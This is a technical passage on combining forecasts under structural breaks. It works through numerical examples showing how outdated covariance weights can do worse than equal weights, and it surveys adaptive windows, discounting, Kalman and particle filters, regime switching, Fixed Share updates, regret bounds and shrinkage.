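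A shock leaves covariance weights unchanged only if it enters every forecast error with the same strength. Suppose a new shock with a variance of 4 enters the first error of the worked example in full and the second at half strength. It adds 4 to the first variance, 1 to the second and 2 to the covariance, and the optimal weight on the first forecast drops from 0.857 to 0.182. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) splits forecast errors into common factors and individual parts, and lets the factor loadings, the strength with which each factor enters each error, change at a break.

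### Shifts in one forecast

Now suppose only the first forecast in the worked example becomes 2 units too low, and the forecaster corrects each forecast by its average error over a rolling window. The table shows what happens as new errors fill the window.

| Share of window before the break | Weight on first forecast | Best weight | MSFE, covariance weights | MSFE, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
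| 1 | 0.857 | 0.261 | 3.90 | 2.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.96 | 1.19 |

Right after the break, the old weights put 86% of the combination on the first forecast, which has just failed. If a is the share of the window that predates the break, the window adds a(1 − a) times the squared shift to that forecast's measured variance, whereas the bias left after correction adds a² times the squared shift to its future MSFE. The two terms are equal when half the window is new. The first forecast gets too much weight before then and too little afterwards, when the break still inflates its measured variance even though the correction has removed most of the bias.

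### Swapped variances

A break can also change the forecasts' reliability without moving their means. Let the two variances in the worked example swap, so that the first forecast now has an error variance of 2.25 and the second a variance of 1, with the covariance still 0.75. The old weights of 0.857 and 0.143 now give an MSFE of

0.857² × 2.25 + 0.143² × 1 + 2 × 0.857 × 0.143 × 0.75 = 1.857.

Equal weights give an MSFE of 1.1875, the same as before the break. The new optimal weights are the old ones reversed, and their MSFE is again 0.964.

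With a share a of old errors in the window, the weight on the first forecast is 0.143 + 0.714a, and the MSFE is

0.964 + 0.893a².

This equals 1.1875 when a is one half, so the estimated weights stay worse than equal weights until half the errors in the window come from after the break. That takes five years with a rolling window of 40 quarters. An expanding window never drops the old errors, so it needs as many new errors as old ones. A forecaster with 20 years of data before the break would wait another 20 years.

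To compare the two methods over a longer history, suppose that such swaps recur at regular intervals, at least one window apart. While the window fills with new errors, a falls steadily from 1 to 0, so a² averages one third and the estimated weights have an average excess loss of 0.893/3 = 0.298. Their excess loss is then zero until the next break. Equal weights have an excess loss of 0.223 throughout. Estimated weights therefore do better on average only if the breaks are more than 0.298/0.223 = 4/3 of a window apart. For a window of 40 quarters, that means more than 53 quarters between breaks, or roughly 60 once the 2.6% loss from sampling error is included.

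The ratio of 4/3 does not depend on the variances and covariance. In any swap, equal weights lie halfway between the old optimum and the new one, so their excess error variance is a quarter of that from fully outdated weights, and one third divided by one quarter is 4/3. A swap is the hardest case for estimation. If the optimal weight alternated between 0.857 and 0.5, with the same variance of the difference between the errors, estimated weights would beat equal weights whenever breaks were at least one window apart.

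The result depends on the regular timing. Suppose instead that a swap is equally likely in every period. Most periods then fall within long spells without a swap, and a swap that comes soon after another restores the regime that fills most of the window. Estimated weights then beat equal weights on average, however often swaps occur. With an average of one swap per window, their MSFE is 1.121, against 1.1875 for equal weights. With an average of four, their advantage shrinks to 0.007, and sampling error in a window of 40 would more than cancel it.

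### How large a change does harm

Outdated weights can do worse than equal weights even when the same forecast remains the better one. This happens once the new optimal weight is closer to one half than to the old weight. In the worked example, the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.857 is 0.679, and the optimum reaches it if the first variance rises from 1 to 1.31 and the second falls from 2.25 to 1.94. The first forecast is still clearly better, but the old weights now favour it so heavily that they do no better than equal weights. After a smaller change, the old weights still do better than equal weights.

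Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which moving the old weights slightly towards equal weights would bring no benefit after the covariance matrix changes. The covariance between the old combination's error and the equal-weighted combination's error must equal the variance of the old combination's error. A shock common to all the forecasts satisfies this condition. Feng and colleagues conclude that weights can remain optimal after some breaks. Their condition establishes this for two forecasts, but with three or more it rules out only a gain from moving towards equal weights, and some other change of weights might still reduce the error.

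### Large weights of opposite sign

Nearly identical forecasts can have large optimal weights of opposite sign. Suppose two forecasts have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.99. The optimal weights are 3.78 and −2.78, and the MSFE is 0.752, a quarter lower than the first forecast's alone. As in the earlier temperature example, the combination corrects the first forecast by adding a multiple of the gap between the two, here 2.78 times the first minus the second.

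If a break lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.9 and leaves both variances unchanged, the MSFE of the old weights rises from 0.752 to 2.83, even though the forecasts are still very similar by ordinary standards. The variance of the gap between the forecasts grows from 0.032 to 0.23, and most of the gap is now noise, which the old weights multiply. The MSFE of equal weights falls slightly, from 1.10 to 1.05, because averaging works better when errors are less correlated.

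A location shift does even more damage. If the second forecast becomes one unit too low, the old weights make the combination 2.78 units too high, which adds 7.7 to the MSFE, compared with 0.25 under equal weights. When all the weights lie between zero and one, the combination's bias cannot exceed the largest individual shift, but this limit does not hold when weights have opposite signs.

Radchenko and colleagues show that biases can produce a negative weight even when forecast errors are uncorrelated. Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with a variance of 1, and the first is too low by 3 units on average and the second by 1. The best weight on the first is then −1/6. Equal biases would cancel out of the formula, as common shifts do. The negative weight is useful while both forecasts miss on the same side. It stops being useful once the forecasters repair their models, but a window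 full of errors from the bad period will keep producing it.

### Gradual change

Gradual change does less damage at any one moment, but the window never catches up with it. When the optimal weights move over time, as Elliott and Liao note, a regression estimates their average and not the weights that suit the next forecast. If the optimal weight changes by g each period and the variance D of the difference between the two errors stays the same, a rolling window of T errors yields the weight that was optimal (T + 1)/2 periods ago. The cost is

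Dg²(T + 1)²/4,

and it persists for as long as the drift does.

For example, suppose the two variances in the worked example swap values at a constant rate over 100 periods. The optimal weight on the first forecast then falls by 0.0071 per period. A rolling window of 40 errors lags by 20.5 periods, which makes the weight 0.146 too high and raises the MSFE by 0.038. Equal weights raise the MSFE by 0.074 on average over the 100 periods, so the lagging weights do better overall, even after sampling error adds another 0.025. Halfway through the drift, however, equal weights are optimal, while the estimated weights still lag. With an expanding window, the lag grows each period.

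### How long the window should be

A shorter window drops outdated errors sooner, which reduces the lag and the bias they cause. But it leaves fewer errors for estimating the weights, which increases their variance.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, analyse a regression whose coefficients change once, at a known date. They show that keeping some data from before the break can give more accurate forecasts than the usual practice of discarding all of it. Each additional old observation increases the squared bias or leaves it unchanged, but it also reduces the variance unless the old data were noisier than the new. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when the noise increased at the break, and when few new observations have arrived.

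Pesaran and Timmermann study ordinary regression coefficients, not combination weights, but with two forecasts the covariance weight is a regression coefficient. Their formula for normal data carries over if D and the optimal MSFE, written M below, are the same before and after the break. With n₀ old errors in a window of n, and a change of Δ in the optimal weight, the expected MSFE is

M + DΔ² × n₀(n₀ + 2)/[n(n + 2)] + M/(n − 2).

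The second term is the squared bias, and the third is the sampling error from the previous section. The next table applies the formula to the worked example with only ten errors since the break. The old optimal weight is 0.857 throughout, and each entry is the expected increase in MSFE over the new optimum.

| Fall in the optimal weight | 10 new errors only | With 10 old errors | With 40 old errors | Equal weights |
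|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.116 |
| 0.3 | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.006 |
| 0.714 (the swap) | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.597 | 0.223 |

After a small break, it is better to keep the old errors, because discarding them would leave the estimated weights no better than equal weights. After a swap, estimated weights beat equal weights only if they use only errors from after the break. In the middle row, equal weights beat the weights estimated from every window because the break happens to move the optimal weight close to one half.

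If breaks recur, the best rolling window length depends on how often they occur. For swaps exactly 100 periods apart, a window of about 20 periods minimizes the combined loss from outdated errors and sampling error. For the steady drift described above, the best length is about 29. A forecaster rarely knows the timing or size of the breaks, and Pesaran and Timmermann stress that both are hard to estimate, especially for small breaks.

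### Why the better model may be the next to fail

Hendry and Clements explain in *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002; final version 2004) why different forecasting models might fail at different times. They assume that the models are misspecified, meaning that they leave out something relevant, and that the variables driving the outcome undergo location shifts.

Suppose that ice-cream sales in a seaside town depend on two uncorrelated variables, the temperature and the number of visitors. One model uses only visitors and the other only temperature. Omitting visitors adds V to the temperature model's MSFE, while omitting temperature adds a smaller amount, kV with k below 1, to the visitor model's. Without a structural break, the visitor model is better, and the average of the two forecasts beats it if k is above one third.

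Then the temperature jumps to a new level, and the squared effect of the jump on sales is s. The temperature model takes the jump into account and is as accurate as before. The visitor model misses it completely. Leaving out the noise that neither model can predict, the MSFEs are now

- kV + s for the visitor model,
- V for the temperature model,
- [(1 + k)V + s]/4 for the average.

If s exceeds (1 − k)V, the ranking reverses. The average beats both models when s is between (1 − 3k)V/3 and (3 − k)V. With k = 0.5 and V = 1, it beats both for any shift with s below 2.5.

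The models' errors may also offset each other when the two predictors are positively correlated. If hot days usually bring visitors, the temperature model attributes part of the visitors' effect to the heat. When the temperature jumps and the visitors don't come, this model predicts too many sales and the visitor model too few, so their average can be close to actual sales. If heat normally keeps visitors away, both models predict too few sales, and averaging helps much less.

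The number of visitors may later shift and reverse the ranking again. Over many such episodes, the plain average can beat each model because each one alternates between forecasting well and badly. But as Hendry and Clements point out, a model may be doing well only because no break has yet hit the variables it omits. Estimation then gives it an above-average weight, and when the break comes, the weighted combination does worse than the plain average.

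In the ice-cream example, a small break is enough to make equal weights better than covariance weights. With k = 0.5 and V = 1, the covariance weights from the stable period are two thirds on the visitor model and one third on the temperature model. After the jump in temperature, the forecast combined with these weights has an MSFE of 0.333 + 0.444s, compared with 0.375 + 0.25s for the equal-weighted average. The average is therefore better once s exceeds 0.21, even though the visitor model remains the better single model until s reaches 0.5.

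If the relationship itself breaks after the forecasts are out, all of them usually err in the same direction, and averaging neither fixes the problem nor makes it worse. In later periods, an equilibrium-correction model, which pulls its forecasts back towards a long-run level, keeps pulling them towards the old level and may forecast badly for many periods. A cruder model, which forecasts only changes, recovers sooner. But before the break, the equilibrium-correction model might have made the cruder one look redundant, so estimated weights would have given the cruder model almost no weight going into the period when it became useful.

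Unlike Smith and Wallis, Hendry and Clements set sampling error aside and suspect that it explains little of the success of averaging. Their algebra compares the average only with the individual models. The claim that the average can also beat estimated weights rests on the verbal argument above and on simulations, and it holds only if past success is a poor guide to which model will fail next. If one model fails at every break and another recovers quickly each time, weights estimated over a window that spans several breaks will shift toward the second model and improve the combined forecast.

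Forecasters can also guard against breaks without combining. Hendry and Clements accept that a single model with both variables should do better than an average of two partial models when the break is in one of the predictors, though not when it is in the relationship itself. They also reanalyse the data Bates and Granger used on the annual output of the UK gas, electricity and water industries. Forecasts from an exponential trend had a sum of squared errors of 84.4, and giving a weight of 0.16 to a linear trend reduced it to 78.8. The linear forecasts were too low on average and the exponential ones too high. Correcting the exponential forecasts for their past average error gave 77.0, and no combination with positive weights on the two corrected forecasts did better. Differencing the exponential model, so that it forecast changes instead of levels, gave 59.0. Most of the benefit of combining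 here came from offsetting biases that a forecaster could have removed directly.

In 2011 Elliott observed that several authors had blamed unstable weights for the puzzle, but few had reported tests that rejected stability.

### When the average beats every single forecast

Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, turn the idea of models taking turns into an exact condition. In their model, one factor drives the outcome with probability p and a second factor drives it otherwise. The factors are uncorrelated, with variances F₁ and F₂. Each of two forecasts tracks one factor with some noise, and n₁ and n₂ are the variances of the noise divided by the variance of the factor concerned. A regression on past data scales each forecast to the outcome. Their Proposition 1 states that the equal-weighted average has a lower MSFE than either forecast if

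(1/3) × [p/(1 − p)]² × R < F₂/F₁ < 3 × [p/(1 − p)]² × R,

where R = (1 + n₂)/(1 + n₁).

Compared with having no forecast, the first forecast lowers the MSFE by p²F₁/(1 + n₁) and the second lowers it by (1 − p)²F₂/(1 + n₂). In these terms, the average beats both forecasts exactly when neither reduction is more than three times the other.

With equal factor variances and equal noise, p must lie between 0.37 and 0.63 to satisfy the condition. Whatever the variances, the highest and lowest odds p/(1 − p) that satisfy it differ by a factor of three. The formula is therefore hard to reconcile with one example in the paper, in which the average wins for every p between 0.2 and 0.8. Correlated factors would not explain the wider range, since Aiolfi and colleagues find that correlation tends to narrow the range.

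The proposition explains why averaging can beat picking one model, but it does not compare the average with estimated weights. Because p is constant, the means, variances and covariances of the errors, averaged over the two states, are constant too, and the best fixed weights can't do worse than equal ones. If the first forecast's contribution is three times the second's, for instance, the average and the first forecast each reduce the MSFE by 3 units, while weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reduce it by 3.25. Sampling error aside, equal weights could beat estimated ones in this model only if the states lasted long enough for an estimation window to reflect mainly one of them, and then changed.

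## Methods that let weights change or hold them back

A forecaster can guard against outdated weights by making them depend more on recent errors, or by limiting how far past errors can move them away from equality. In every method below, weights that adapt faster have larger sampling error because they are effectively estimated from fewer errors. Keeping weights closer to equality reduces sampling error but gives up part of the gain from good weights.

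### Rolling windows and discounted errors

A rolling window gives the last T errors equal influence and older errors none. Each period, discounting instead multiplies the influence of every past error by a factor γ slightly below one. After each outcome, the new estimate of the covariance matrix is γ times the old estimate plus (1 − γ) times the squares and products of the latest errors. The usual formula then turns this matrix into covariance weights.

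An estimate with discount factor γ has about the same sampling error as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) errors, which is its effective sample size. This is 39 errors for a factor of 0.95 and 19 for a factor of 0.9. A factor of 0.95 also gives the errors the same average age as a 39-error window, 20 periods.

However, discounting and the window lose the influence of an old regime at different speeds. If the two variances swap in the worked example (error variances of 1 and 2.25, covariance 0.75), errors from before the swap make up less than half of the discounted estimate after 14 periods and less than half of the window estimate after 20. After 39 periods the window contains none of them, but they still make up 14% of the discounted estimate. Ignoring sampling error, the total excess squared error over the whole adjustment is 9.2 with discounting and 12.1 with the window.

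The best weights on past observations depend on how the process changes. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived them for forecasting a series with a changing mean. If the mean takes a small random step every period, the best weights decline almost exponentially with age, as weights do under discounting. If the mean shifts once, all observations before the break get the same weight, and all those after it get the same higher weight.

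For example, suppose that 10 of 100 observations come after a break, and that the shift is half the standard deviation of the noise. Each new observation should get 23.5 times the weight of each old one, but the 90 old observations together still get 28% of the total. After several breaks, it may not be best to give the newest regime the highest weight, because data from an earlier regime can offset a bias in the opposite direction.

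These step weights require the date and size of the break. Pesaran and colleagues show that an accurate date generally matters more than an exact size. To avoid estimating either one, they construct robust weights by averaging the best weights over all possible break dates, treating each date as equally likely.

### Averaging over estimation windows

Another way to avoid dating the break is to use several estimation windows. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, estimate the same model on windows of different lengths, all ending with the latest observation, and take the simple average of the resulting forecasts. The forecaster then doesn't have to choose between a short window and a long one.

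For a series whose mean has shifted once, Pesaran and Pick prove that this average has a smaller bias than a forecast from the longest window alone. One of their calculations uses 100 observations and averages over every window of at least two observations. Without a break, averaging raises the MSFE by 0.009 times the noise variance. If the mean shifted by one standard deviation ten periods ago, averaging lowers the MSFE by 0.337 times the noise variance.

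The same idea works for combination weights. Suppose a forecaster estimates covariance weights from the last 10, 20, 30 and 40 errors and averages the four combined forecasts, which is the same as averaging the four sets of weights. Ten periods after the swap in the worked example, the shares of outdated errors in the four windows are zero, one half, two thirds and three quarters. The average weight on the first forecast is 0.485. Ignoring sampling error, the MSFE is 0.205 above the new optimum, compared with 0.223 for equal weights and 0.502 for the 40-error window alone.

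A forecaster who knew the date of the swap would do even better with the ten-error window, whose excess of 0.121 comes entirely from sampling error. When nothing changes, the average of the four windows has about as much sampling error as a single window of 27 errors.

Window averaging is also a form of discounting. For a simple mean, averaging over all windows of 1 to 40 observations gives the latest observation 10.7% of the total weight, the tenth-latest 3.6% and the oldest 0.06%. Discarding all data before the break and averaging over every possible break date gives the same weights.

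### Weights that drift

A more explicit approach is to model how the weights change. Diebold and Pauly (1987), in *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, let the coefficients of a combining regression vary over time. In the simplest version with two forecasts, the optimal weight on the first follows a random walk, meaning that it changes by a small random amount each period. The Kalman filter, a method for estimating quantities that can't be observed directly, then updates the estimated weight after each outcome.

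Write m for the current estimate of the weight, P for the variance of that estimate, q for the variance of the random step and M for the MSFE of the optimal combination. Let x be the first forecast minus the second. The filter repeats three steps:

1. Before the outcome arrives, keep m as it is but raise its variance to P + q, because the true weight may have moved.
2. After the outcome, add K times the combined forecast's error to m, where K = (P + q)x / [(P + q)x² + M].
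3. Multiply the variance by 1 − Kx, because the outcome has provided information about the weight.

Suppose m is 0.857, P + q is 0.02, M is 0.964, and the forecasts are 3 and 1. The combined forecast is then 2.71. If the outcome is 2, the combined error is −0.71, K is 0.038 and the weight falls to 0.830. If the forecasts had been only 0.2 apart, the same combined error would have lowered the weight by 0.003.

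The step variance q determines how fast the filter forgets. With a constant q, the filter soon behaves much like discounting. From the formulas of Pesaran and colleagues, the matching discount factor satisfies

(1 − γ)/√γ = √(qD/M),

where D is the variance of the difference between the two errors, here 1.75. This treats the squared gap between the forecasts as if it always equalled its average. A step with a standard deviation of 0.02 corresponds to a factor of 0.973 and 74 effective errors, and one of 0.05 to a factor of 0.935 and 30 effective errors. The random walk assumes that small changes never stop. If the weight instead jumps once, the filter spreads the adjustment over many periods, then keeps discounting useful errors after the jump is over.

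Dynamic model averaging replaces the random walk with a forgetting factor, α. The forecaster starts with the probability that each model is currently correct, raises each probability to the power α, rescales them to sum to one, and then updates them by how well each model predicted the new outcome. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) uses this scheme and notes that α = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian model averaging, which does not discount past performance. With α = 0.95, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.89 and 0.11 before the new outcome arrives. The update scores each model separately, so the weights do not account for how the models' errors covary.

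### Particle filtering

A random-walk weight can drift below zero or above one. To prevent this, some Bayesian methods give each forecast a hidden score that follows a random walk, and set its weight to the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The weights are then always positive and sum to one, but they are not linear in the scores, so the ordinary Kalman filter does not apply exactly.

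Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, use simulation instead. They start with many "particles", each a guess at all the hidden scores. Every period, the algorithm moves each particle by a random step and computes the combined forecast its scores imply. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm gives more importance to particles whose combined forecasts were close and less to the others. When only a few particles hold most of the importance, it draws a new set in proportion to importance and gives the new particles equal importance. Because a particle's importance depends on its combined forecast, two forecasts with offsetting errors can both keep a high weight.

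Luo and colleagues add a signal from the current forecasts, which is available before the outcome. Each forecast's score depends on its previous score and on its diversity, which is the sum of its squared distances from the other forecasts, divided by the total of these sums across all forecasts. With forecasts of 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, the diversities are 0.28, 0.23 and 0.50. The algorithm learns the coefficient on diversity along with the scores. In their applications, the coefficient was consistently positive, which favours the outlying forecast.

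Luo and colleagues argue that this lets the weights anticipate structural change. The signal shows that the models have started to disagree, but not which of them is right. With two forecasts it has no effect, because each one's diversity is always one half.

### Weights that switch between regimes

When change is sudden and old conditions return, a forecaster can keep a separate set of weights for each regime. Deutsch, Granger and Teräsvirta proposed this in *The combination of forecasts using changing weights* (1994). In a switching regression, the weights jump when an indicator crosses a threshold, such as inflation passing 4%. In a smooth transition regression, they move gradually from one set to the other as the indicator rises. A forecaster who doesn't know the regimes has to estimate them too.

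Elliott and Timmermann (2005) instead model the regimes as a hidden Markov chain, so the probability of each regime next period depends only on the current regime. The forecaster never observes the regime but infers each regime's probability from the outcomes and forecasts.

In the worked example, suppose that regime A has the original variances, regime B has them swapped, and each regime continues into the next period with a probability of 0.95. If the probability of A for the coming period is 0.86, the best weight on the first forecast is 0.143 + 0.714 × 0.86 = 0.757. The first forecast then misses by 2 and the second by 0.5, both on the same side. With normal errors, this pair of misses is four times as likely in regime B as in regime A. The probability of A therefore falls to 0.605, or 0.595 for the next period after allowing for a switch, and this single outcome lowers the weight to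 0.567.

This speed comes from knowing both regimes in advance. The model learns the weights for regime B only from earlier visits to regime B, and neither set of weights fits conditions that have never occurred before. Adding regimes also leaves fewer past forecast errors for estimating each regime's weights. *FACTS-MAS* (2026), a forecasting system made up of several AI agents, bases its weights on each agent's recent skill relative to a simple reference forecast. Validation data determine whether it uses separate weights for each regime or forecast horizon, because finer divisions leave fewer observations for each set of weights.

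### Model averaging over nearby periods

Sun, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Time-varying model averaging*, assume only that the models' parameters and the best weights change smoothly, not that they follow a random walk or switch between a fixed set of regimes. Their method fits each candidate model separately for each date, giving nearby observations more influence than distant ones. A bandwidth sets how wide a span of dates counts as nearby.

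The weights come from a jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time. For each observation near the date of interest, the method predicts the outcome from each model, fitted without that observation. It then chooses the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise the squared errors of the combined prediction, again counting nearby periods more. Leaving out the observation matters because a complicated model can fit the data used to estimate it without predicting well.

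Sun and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the method's local squared error approaches that of the best possible weights at each date. The proof requires the bandwidth to cover a shrinking fraction of the sample but a growing number of observations. In a short record, a bandwidth that covers a small fraction of the sample contains few observations. *A Tutorial on Estimating Time-Varying Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017) explains that, in a related method, a smaller bandwidth makes the estimates more sensitive to changes, while a bandwidth that covers almost the entire series prevents them from recovering parameters that vary widely. Forecasts are made at the end of the sample, where the neighbourhood contains only past observations.

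### Multiplicative updates

The exponentially weighted average updates the weights without a model of how they change over time. After each outcome, it multiplies every forecast's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one. The loss is often the squared or absolute error, and η is the learning rate.

Without adjustments, this method adds up all past losses and gives the most weight to the forecast with the lowest total. In the worked example, with squared errors and η = 0.5, the log ratio of the two weights grows by 0.625 per period on average. After 40 periods of average losses, almost all the weight is on the first forecast, although the covariance weights are 0.857 and 0.143. If the variances then swap, the second forecast takes another 40 periods to regain a weight of one half. Yang's AFTER algorithm has the same long memory, but it scales the squared errors by their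 estimated variance, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose η.

Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, shortens the memory by redistributing a small fraction of the total weight equally in every period. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, use a version of it to combine UK inflation forecasts. With N forecasts and a redistributed fraction α, each weight v becomes

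[(1 − α)v + α/N] × exp(−η × loss),

rescaled so that the weights sum to one. No forecast's weight can decay to almost nothing, so a forecast that improves can recover quickly. With α = 0.02 in the example above, the second forecast passes one half about six periods after the swap instead of 40.

The learning rate, η, controls the other side of the trade-off. A high η makes the weights react sooner to the average difference between the two squared errors, but also to the noise around it. In the worked example, the difference averages 1.25 and has a standard deviation of 3.1 from period to period. Chen and colleagues fix η at 0.5 for their absolute errors. As a check, they let it move in small steps according to which rate worked best over the previous 60 months.

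Outcomes also arrive late, so a 12-month-ahead forecast cannot affect the weights until those 12 months have passed. Chen and colleagues therefore update on the losses already known and apply only the redistribution step for the months in between. With α = 0.02, this spreads 22% of the total weight equally at a 12-month horizon and 38% at 24 months, so the weights are closer to equal at longer horizons.

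Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, use the exponentially weighted average to combine a fixed forecasting model with two methods for correcting its errors. They first run the update on earlier data so that the starting weights are based on some evidence. They warn that the combined methods must change slowly compared with the delay in outcomes, because otherwise the losses measure an earlier version of a method that has since changed.

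### What a regret bound promises

Regret is an algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of some benchmark chosen with hindsight. A regret bound limits this difference for any sequence of outcomes, provided the losses stay within a known range. The bound requires neither stationarity nor a model of the breaks.

The simplest benchmark is the best single forecast over all n periods. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) gives a bound proportional to √(n ln N) on the excess loss of the exponentially weighted average relative to this benchmark, where N is the number of forecasts. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the forecaster chooses the best learning rate, the standard bound is √(n ln N / 2). For two forecasts, this bound averages 0.059 per period after 100 periods and 0.029 after 400.

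A small regret is worth little if the benchmark is poor. Suppose the variances in the worked example swap halfway through the record. The MSFEs of four possible benchmarks are then:

| Benchmark chosen with hindsight | MSFE |
|---|---|
| Best single forecast, fixed | 1.625 |
| Best weights, fixed | 1.1875 |
| Best single forecast, changed at the swap | 1.000 |
| Best weights, changed at the swap | 0.964 |

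Each forecast is good half the time and poor the other half. An algorithm could match the best single forecast and still do much worse than equal weights, which are the best fixed weights here.

Dynamic regret uses a changing benchmark. Chen and colleagues give a bound for Fixed Share against the best sequence of forecasts with up to S switches. Part of it is a cost of learning from delayed losses, in proportion to ηnh for a horizon of h periods. The rest is 1/η times

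(S + 1) ln N + S ln(1/α) + (n − S − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)).

With three forecasts, 215 months, four switches and α = 0.02, this expression equals 25.4. If the comparison is only with the best fixed forecast, no redistribution is needed and the expression falls to ln 3, or 1.1. The guarantee that allows for switches is therefore stronger, but its bound is looser. Adding a forecast also loosens the bound, so Chen and colleagues admit a new one only if a statistical test shows that it beat every forecast already included, either overall or during some stretch of six to twelve months.

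The benchmark can also be a changing set of weights. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) measures the total distance these weights move, called the path length P. For convex losses, the best achievable bound on total regret over n periods grows roughly in proportion to √((1 + P)n). A few breaks add little to P, so the average regret per period shrinks over time. If the best weights keep moving by the same amount every period, P grows in proportion to n and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret will shrink.

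Interval regret compares the algorithm with the best fixed choice within every stretch of time, however short. Wang, Zhao and Zhou prove that the best possible interval regret does not in general guarantee the best possible dynamic regret. The guarantee does hold when the algorithm chooses weights on a set of forecasts and its loss is the weighted average of their individual losses, as Luo and Schapire proved in 2015.

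### Restricting the covariances

The methods so far determine which errors count. A forecaster can also limit how much those errors affect the weights. The simplest way is to use inverse-MSFE weights, which ignore the covariances. Less drastic methods keep some information about the covariances. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Soule and colleagues that keeps each forecaster's variance but assumes the same correlation for every pair. Combining ten forecasts then requires estimating 11 numbers instead of 55.

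When forecasters predict several related series, they can also choose which blocks of covariances to keep. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) compares a full covariance matrix with three restricted ones on day-ahead electricity prices. The first keeps only the covariances among each expert's own errors, the second keeps only those among different experts' errors for the same quantity, and the third keeps no covariances.

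Linear shrinkage leaves the variances alone and multiplies every covariance by 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1. In the worked example, λ = 0.5 cuts the covariance from 0.75 to 0.375 and the weight on the first forecast from 0.857 to 0.75. At λ = 1 the weight is 0.692, the same as the inverse-MSFE weight. Nonlinear shrinkage adjusts the eigenvalues of the whole matrix, so it changes the variances too. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (2024) points out that the sample matrix has no inverse when there are more forecasts than past errors, so some adjustment of this kind is then unavoidable.

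Adding the same amount λ to every variance pulls the weights towards equality instead. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) shows that this is equivalent to a ridge penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and that the weights approach equality as λ grows. With two forecasts, each weight's distance from one half is multiplied by D/(D + 2λ). In the worked example, λ = 0.875 moves the weights halfway to equality. If the forecasts were so similar that D was 0.02, the same λ would leave only 1% of the distance. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights most when the forecasts are nearly identical and the estimated weights are least stable.

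*Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* restricts the inverse of the covariance matrix, which the weight formula uses. A zero in the inverse means two forecasters' errors are unrelated after accounting for all the other forecasters' errors. Shared shocks make zeros implausible, so the method first removes the common factors and then applies a penalty that sets many of the remaining entries to zero. A version for structural breaks estimates a separate inverse for each regime, using data from both sides of the break. This version handles breaks that happened before the forecast, but not those between the forecast and the outcome.

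Forbidding negative weights helps most when the forecasts are nearly identical. If two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.99, even the worst weights between zero and one raise the MSFE only 0.5% above its minimum. Unrestricted weights estimated from 40 past errors raise it by an average of 2.6%. Multiplicative updates and exponential scores never produce negative weights.

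### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A forecaster can also shrink the weights themselves. Feng and colleagues describe combinations on a straight line between estimated optimal weights and equal weights, with the data determining the position on the line. The forecaster keeps a share k of the estimated weights' distance from equal weights. In the worked example, k = 0.5 lowers the weight on the first forecast from 0.857 to 0.679.

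| Share kept (k) | Weight on first forecast | MSFE before the swap | MSFE just after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.964 | 1.857 |
| 0.5 | 0.679 | 1.020 | 1.467 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.1875 | 1.1875 |

Shrinking halfway to equal weights reduces the gain over them before the swap from 0.223 to 0.167, and the loss relative to them after the swap from 0.670 to 0.279. Three quarters of the gain remains but only about two fifths of the loss, because the MSFE rises with the square of the distance from the optimal weight.

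If the weights are outdated for a fraction p of the time, the best share of their distance from equal weights to keep is 1 − 2p, or 80% when p = 0.1. Unshrunk weights do better than equal weights only if p is below one quarter. Shrinking them halfway toward equal weights raises this limit to three eighths.

Shrinkage also reduces sampling error, even when nothing changes. Let g be the share by which the MSFE of equal weights exceeds the optimum, and s the share that sampling error adds to it, which is (N − 1)/(T − N) under the assumptions of the second section. Keeping a share k of the estimated distance then raises the MSFE by

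(1 − k)²g + k²s,

and the best choice is k = g/(g + s). With ten forecasts and 40 past errors, s is 30%. If g is 10%, the best k is one quarter and the MSFE is 7.5% above the optimum, against 10% for equal weights and 30% for the unshrunk estimates. When equal and estimated weights are equally accurate on average, the point halfway between them has only half the excess of either. In practice g is unknown, and estimating it from a short record adds error of its own.

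According to *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007), Clemen and Winkler proposed an older, Bayesian version in 1986 that treats equal weights as a prior belief and updates them with the data. The resulting weights are a matrix-weighted average of the prior and the regression weights, so the method can shrink some combinations of weights more than others, depending on how much information past errors provide about each.

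Shrinkage can also speed up adaptation by allowing a shorter estimation window. Shrinking the weights halfway toward equality cuts the loss from sampling error to a quarter. With two forecasts, a window of 12 errors then has the same sampling loss as a window of 42 without shrinkage, and it drops the last errors from an old regime 30 periods sooner. In quiet times, however, shrinkage gives up part of the gain over equal weights, 0.056 in the worked example.

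### Ensembles that also use the current forecasts

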